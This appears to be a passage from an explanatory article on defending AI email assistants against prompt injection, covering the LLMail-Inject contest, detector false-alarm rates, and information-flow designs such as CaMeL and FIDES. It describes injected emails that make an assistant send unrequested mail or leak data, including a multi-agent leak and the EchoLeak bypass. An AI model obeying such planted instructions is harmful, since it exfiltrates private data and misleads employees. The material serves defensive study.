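Ordinary software controls which documents reach an assistant's model and which of the model's requests take effect. A company can use that software to limit the harm from an outsider's email even if the model can't distinguish the email from an employee's words.

### Rules for retrieving outside mail

Excluding all outside mail would also lose messages from clients and suppliers. Instead, the assistant could search internal documents by default and add outside mail only when the employee mentions a client or asks what somebody outside the company wrote. It would then answer the expenses question without the outsider's email but could still find a supplier's delivery date. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) suggest something similar for a user who wants a password reset link. The assistant could return only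 links from trusted addresses, and perhaps infer from the request which domains to trust.

Rules like these depend on the sender field, which anyone can forge. A mail server can check the address if the sender's domain has a DMARC policy, a published rule for handling forged mail. The check doesn't help if a colleague forwards the guide.

Tran and colleagues list two further places to intervene. A reranker can rank suspicious passages lower, and traceback methods identify the document responsible for a bad answer. Someone can then delete the document, but this doesn't help an employee who has already acted on the answer and sent off her receipts.

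A company can also keep outside mail and label it as such. Ahmed and colleagues rank sources by provenance when their software assembles the prompt, and combine this with a filter on what the user types and an audit of the output. In tests on 5,080 samples and three models, the combination cut the attack success rate from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, while the best single layer left it at about 39 per cent. The framework doesn't change the model, so a label in the prompt presumably helps only to the extent that it affects the model's output.

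A label meant for the employee avoids this problem. The software can use the mail server's record to print "outside sender" next to a source in the answer, and nothing in the email can remove the label. This is one of the few controls that could help against the false receipts address, if the employee reads the label.

### LLMail-Inject, a contest against an email assistant

A classifier can screen whatever the retriever returns before the model reads it. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) tested several such classifiers in a public contest. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants submitted 461,640 emails designed to attack a simulated email assistant. An attack succeeded if the retriever returned the email, the active defence didn't flag it, and the assistant then sent an email the user had not asked for, with the recipient and content the attacker wanted.

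| Scenario | What the user asks for | Where the attacker's email is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A summary of the two latest emails | Always included, in last place |
| 2 | A summary of the ten latest emails | Always included, in the middle |
| 3 | Information about a named project | Included if it ranks in the top ten |
| 4 | Information about a quarterly budget | Included if it ranks in the top ten |

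In the fourth scenario, the assistant also had to send a profit forecast from somebody else's email. The models were GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3, a smaller open model from Microsoft.

Participants knew how the scenarios and defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which stages it had passed. A real outsider would rarely get so much feedback. But the organisers withheld the system prompt and the exact name of the sending tool.

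The defences were spotlighting and three detectors. One detector was Prompt Shield, a text classifier that Microsoft uses in production. Another was TaskTracker, which looks for changes in a model's activations after it reads a document. The third was an "LLM judge", a language model prompted to flag injections. In some rounds, an attack had to get past all the defences at once.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Average failed attempts before success | Attacks detected | False alarms |
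|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 89 | 60.4% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | not reported | not applicable | not applicable |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 76.1% | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 99.4% | 5.0% |
| All together | 16.6% | not reported | 99.8% | 10.0% |

The first column of results covers the teams that tried the fourth scenario against GPT-4o-mini, and the second is an average over all four scenarios. The researchers measured detection rates by rerunning the detectors on 25,323 emails that had caused a model to call the sending tool. They measured false alarms separately on 1,000 real Enron emails, possibly with different thresholds.

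Less than 1 per cent of the attempts in the first phase succeeded. Of about 371,000 emails, 362,000 reached the model's context window, 180,000 of those went undetected, and only 3,000 of the undetected ones produced exactly the email the attacker wanted. Evading detection also seems to have made attacks weaker. The models called the sending tool for 19 per cent of detected emails but only 4 per cent of undetected ones, perhaps because a well-disguised instruction is also harder for the model to recognise.

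The low success rate per attempt is not very reassuring, because one team in six eventually beat all the defences combined. Some of the successful emails looked like ordinary work mail, including one written as a message from a stressed colleague who needed a confirmation sent before the boss lost patience.

The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase, which used only the two summary scenarios. In that phase, no team beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini, though at least three teams beat it on Phi-3. The organisers changed several defences at once, so they can't say which change made the difference.

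They also replayed the contest's attacks on models that weren't used in it, without detectors. The attacks succeeded 58 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 32 per cent on Meta SecAlign and 22.8 per cent on GPT-5, even though GPT-5 received the emails in a tool message. When GPT-5.4 wrote 500 new attacks using the contest's techniques, 18 per cent worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2 per cent on GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 didn't revise the attacks that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

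### How many alarms are false

A detector with excellent test scores can still be almost always wrong when it raises an alarm, because attacks are rare. Let p be the share of emails that are hostile, d the share of hostile emails that the detector catches and f the share of honest emails that it flags. Then

false alarms per attack caught = (1 − p) f / (p d)

In a hypothetical example, one email in 100,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 99 per cent of malicious emails and flags 1 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of ten million emails, it would catch 99 of the 100 malicious ones. It would also flag about 100,000 legitimate emails, or roughly 1,000 for each attack caught.

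The LLM judge would raise about 5,000 false alarms for each attack it caught, given its measured rates and the same assumed share of hostile mail. The text classifier might do better, since it raised no false alarms on the Enron sample. But a sample of 1,000 emails can't rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 500 false alarms per attack caught. The classifier also missed about two attacks in five.

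Nobody knows what share of email is hostile, and it probably varies a lot between employees. If one email in 1,000 were hostile, the detector in the first example would raise only about ten false alarms for each attack it caught.

No security team would review 1,000 alarms to find one attack, so the software would have to act on its own. It could hide a flagged email from the assistant but leave it in the mailbox. The assistant would then miss 1 per cent of legitimate mail, much of it probably messages that tell the employee to do something, and the employee might never notice that an answer was incomplete.

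Detectors can raise fewer false alarms if they check the user's question along with the retrieved text. "Delete all previous output" is normal in a manual for a disk utility but suspicious in a news article. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to judge the question and text together. It caught 99.4 per cent of attacks with 2.6 per cent false alarms. Meta's Prompt-Guard-86M, which was given only the retrieved text, caught 90 per cent but raised false alarms on 69 per cent of harmless texts.

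Rai is an independent researcher. The new detector's test data came from the same synthetic source as its training data, which favours it. It caught almost none of the planted falsehoods from PoisonedRAG. It looks for instructions that don't fit the question, so it would probably miss the false address for receipts too.

### Labels that follow the data

Detection may fail, so another approach is to assume that any outside text could be hostile and restrict what it can affect. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, does this by attaching a label to every piece of data and updating the labels as a program combines the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes its recent use in AI agents, where the system checks the labels against fixed rules before the agent calls a tool.

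An integrity label is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, so a summary of the HR policy and the outsider's email is untrusted too. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and text derived from two sources gets only the readers they have in common:

readers(a combined with b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Suppose only an employee and HR are allowed to read a salary letter, while the employee, HR and a supplier are allowed to read an email thread. Then only the employee and HR may read a summary of both.

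Costa and colleagues give two basic rules, neither of which depends on recognising an attack. A consequential action, such as a bank transfer, may go ahead only if both the decision to take it and its details derive from trusted data. A message may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ readers(message), meaning that every recipient is allowed to read it. The second rule alone doesn't stop an injection from causing an action, but it limits what the action can leak.

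The labels are hard to use with language models. Any token in the context window can influence what a model writes, so after the model reads one stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. An assistant that follows the first rule could not act for the rest of the task.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern as a defense against prompt injection. One model plans and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a second, quarantined model that can't call tools. CaMeL and FIDES build on this pattern.

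### The expenses question in CaMeL

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, comes from Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind called *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how it works. The planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. For "How do I claim travel expenses?" the program might look like this in simplified form:

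```
passages = search("claim travel expenses")
answer = read("Explain how to claim and where to send receipts", passages)
show_user(answer)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, then runs the plan. It carries out the search and stores the three chunks in the variable `passages` with labels that record their sources and permitted readers. The quarantined model receives the chunks, including the outsider's instruction, and writes an answer. The interpreter stores the answer with labels inherited from all three chunks and shows it to the employee.

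The outsider's request for subject lines now achieves very little, because the planner never receives it and the quarantined model has no tool for fetching the latest emails. At worst, the answer would include subject lines that were already in the three chunks.

The false receipts address can still reach the employee. The quarantined model may copy it into the answer, which the plan then shows her, as she requested. CaMeL has worked correctly, because she asked for information and the outsider's email supplied it.

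If she had asked the assistant to send the receipts itself, the plan would have ended differently:

```
address = read("Find the address for receipts", passages)
send_email(to=address, attachment=receipts)
```

Before every tool call, the interpreter passes the arguments and their labels to a policy, which returns "allow" or "deny". A policy could require that a recipient's address come from the user or a trusted source. Such a policy would deny this call because the address derives partly from an outsider's email.

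But the policy would also deny the call if the quarantined model had picked the correct address from the HR policy. The model read all three chunks, so anything it writes inherits the outsider's label. The plan could avoid this by searching only HR's documents. Costa and colleagues describe another remedy, proposed by Siddiqui and others, which finds the smaller set of inputs that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone.

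### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, meaning that the assistant can only follow paths in a plan that the planner wrote from trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which branch the interpreter takes, for example if the plan checks whether an email mentions a deadline, but it can't add a branch. CaMeL's policies separately restrict what data each tool call may contain.

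The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to systems with several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one in which a coordinating agent asked a second agent for job applicants' details and told a third to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent used CaMeL, with no additional data policies. An instruction hidden in the database passed harmlessly through the first two agents as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

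On the researchers' benchmark for multi-agent systems, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to zero when agents passed instructions and untrusted data to each other through separate channels. This also reduced task completion, though less for the strongest models. An attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the weakness that remains when each agent uses CaMeL separately, so such attacks might succeed more often than the benchmark's 0.2 per cent suggests.

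CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the reduction "comparatively modest", and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance on AgentDojo as comparable, with nearly all attacks blocked. Neither description gives a completion rate, and one of the Peters-Gill paper's authors also worked on CaMeL.

Planning everything in advance suits some requests better than others. The planner can write a program for the expenses question without reading any mail. A program for "Deal with this morning's email" would have to cover every kind of request the emails might contain.

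### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, handles more of these requests because its planner chooses one step at a time. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the planner's current context, FIDES puts the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it or, as a last resort, read it. Reading it makes the planner's context untrusted, so later actions may fail the policy check.

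Suppose the employee asks the assistant to add a meeting to her calendar if any of her three latest emails requests one. The software stores the emails in variables, and the planner has the quarantined model check them for a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the reply to the planner to yes or no, which leaves no room for an injected instruction. If the reply is yes, the planner has the quarantined model extract the date and time into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool. An outsider can still get a false meeting added, but can't make the planner do anything it wouldn't do for a genuine request.

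Even when this protection works, it blocks only direct flows of private data to people who shouldn't see it. An observer might still learn something from which tools the assistant calls. Costa and colleagues also treat answers to the user as inconsequential by default, so FIDES doesn't stop the false receipts address either.

FIDES's developers tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they manually removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that their policies allowed, the number of successful attacks was 152 against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES without policy checks and none against FIDES with them. The zero is partly due to the set-up, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. They therefore knew in advance where the attacks would be, while a company labelling its own data would have to guess.

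The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Assistant | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would compare it with the assistant it already has. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50 per cent of tasks, and the unprotected assistant completed 84 per cent. The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than an ordinary assistant under the same policies.

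Some of this loss was intentional. Many banking tasks required the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies prohibit. In other cases GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls, and a better model would make fewer such mistakes. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41 per cent. Without policy checks, it came within 6.3 per cent of the ordinary assistant. Current models are much stronger than o1, so the avoidable part of the loss has probably shrunk, but the policies would still block the tasks they prohibit, however good the model.

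### Links, images and sending

Limits on output apply after the model has written its answer, so they can stop a leak even if every earlier control has failed. The EchoLeak attack got past Copilot's limits because a link filter missed some ways of writing a link and an allowed Microsoft service fetched outside addresses.

A stricter design would block images from addresses the model wrote and show a link only if its address already appears in a retrieved document. The model could then pass on a supplier's link but couldn't build a new address containing private data. An attacker could still plant a link to a fake login page, since that address would be in the document.

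In information-flow terms, loading an image sends a message to the owner of the server. The rule R ⊆ readers(message) would block an image address derived from the employee's private mail, however the model formatted it. But the rule works only if the software recognises every feature that contacts a server as a way of sending data, and the attacks on Copilot repeatedly used features that Microsoft had overlooked. Presumably for this reason, Costa and colleagues' policies allowed an assistant that had read untrusted text to send Slack messages only if the messages contained no web addresses.

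Email is harder to restrict because sending it is part of the assistant's job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that an isolated environment that allows outgoing mail doesn't stop an injection from sending private data in a plausible email. A company could limit the assistant to recipients the employee named in her request, or to internal addresses. The second limit would still have allowed the self-addressed emails that Copilot's Cowork could leak files through.

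### Asking the user

The software can ask the employee to approve a risky action instead of blocking it. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading, and that attackers can use social engineering to get approval.

The base-rate problem also applies to approval requests. If nearly all of them concern honest tasks, employees learn that "yes" is nearly always the right answer. Enforcing the policies lowered FIDES's completion rate on banking tasks from 65 to 52.5 per cent with no attacker present. If the software had asked for approval instead of blocking actions, the user would have seen repeated warnings about legitimate work.

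Approval requests work better if they are rare and tell the user something new. "Create calendar event?" probably wouldn't have stopped the attack on Gemini, because the action looked normal. The user would have had a reason to refuse if the request had shown that the event's description contained a summary of private meetings and that an outsider's invitation was in the context window. The software should write this text from its own records, since a model that has read the invitation might describe the action misleadingly.

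### What the vendors deploy

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers building their own agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) explains that developers can have the software block an action that breaks a policy or ask a person to approve it. The post doesn't mention Copilot.

FIDES requires developers to label each data source themselves, and it treats anything they forget to label as trusted and public. This default is convenient but dangerous, since forgetting to label one mail tool would let a stranger's text pass as trusted. When FIDES blocks an action and asks the user for approval, the request leaves out some of the label information behind the block. Microsoft also advises developers that they can do without FIDES if an agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is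 "a wrong answer, not a wrong action". But a wrong answer can lead directly to a wrong action by the user, as when an employee sends her receipts to the wrong address because the assistant gave it to her.

The post is cautious about whether models will ever resist injections reliably. It describes modern models as good at resisting obvious attacks, but says that "the agent only has to be wrong once". It promises certainty only for the policy checks.

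Google's detector for Gemini and OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy training, both described earlier, depend on a model's judgement. In 2024, OpenAI's researchers thought powerful attacks would probably get past the training.

### Whether the problem is manageable

The best argument that prompt injection is manageable is that security no longer has to depend on the model's judgement. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (April 2025) wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in two and a half years until CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (June 2025) recommended a paper of the same name by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. They propose designs that stop an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, and consider the loss of usefulness worth accepting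 for security.

Companies also still face other kinds of email fraud. When a supplier's bank details change, a careful finance department phones the supplier on a number it already has to confirm the change. The same habit would protect against a false address for receipts, regardless of the assistant's answer.

The argument against these controls is that they give the weakest protection to the assistants vendors most want to sell. A fixed plan and a short list of allowed actions suit an assistant that answers questions about expenses. An assistant that handles a whole inbox has to let strangers' emails influence what it does, and the policies either prevent this or leave the decision to an employee who may be too tired to check it carefully. The strictest controls also require accurate labels across a company's mail and files, and forwarding and copying make those labels less reliable.

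The comparison with ordinary fraud also has a weakness. An employee who reads a fraudulent email can notice an unfamiliar sender, an odd tone or a strange request. When an assistant rewrites the email in its own words and combines it with genuine HR policy, the employee loses most of these clues unless the software displays the sender's name with the answer.
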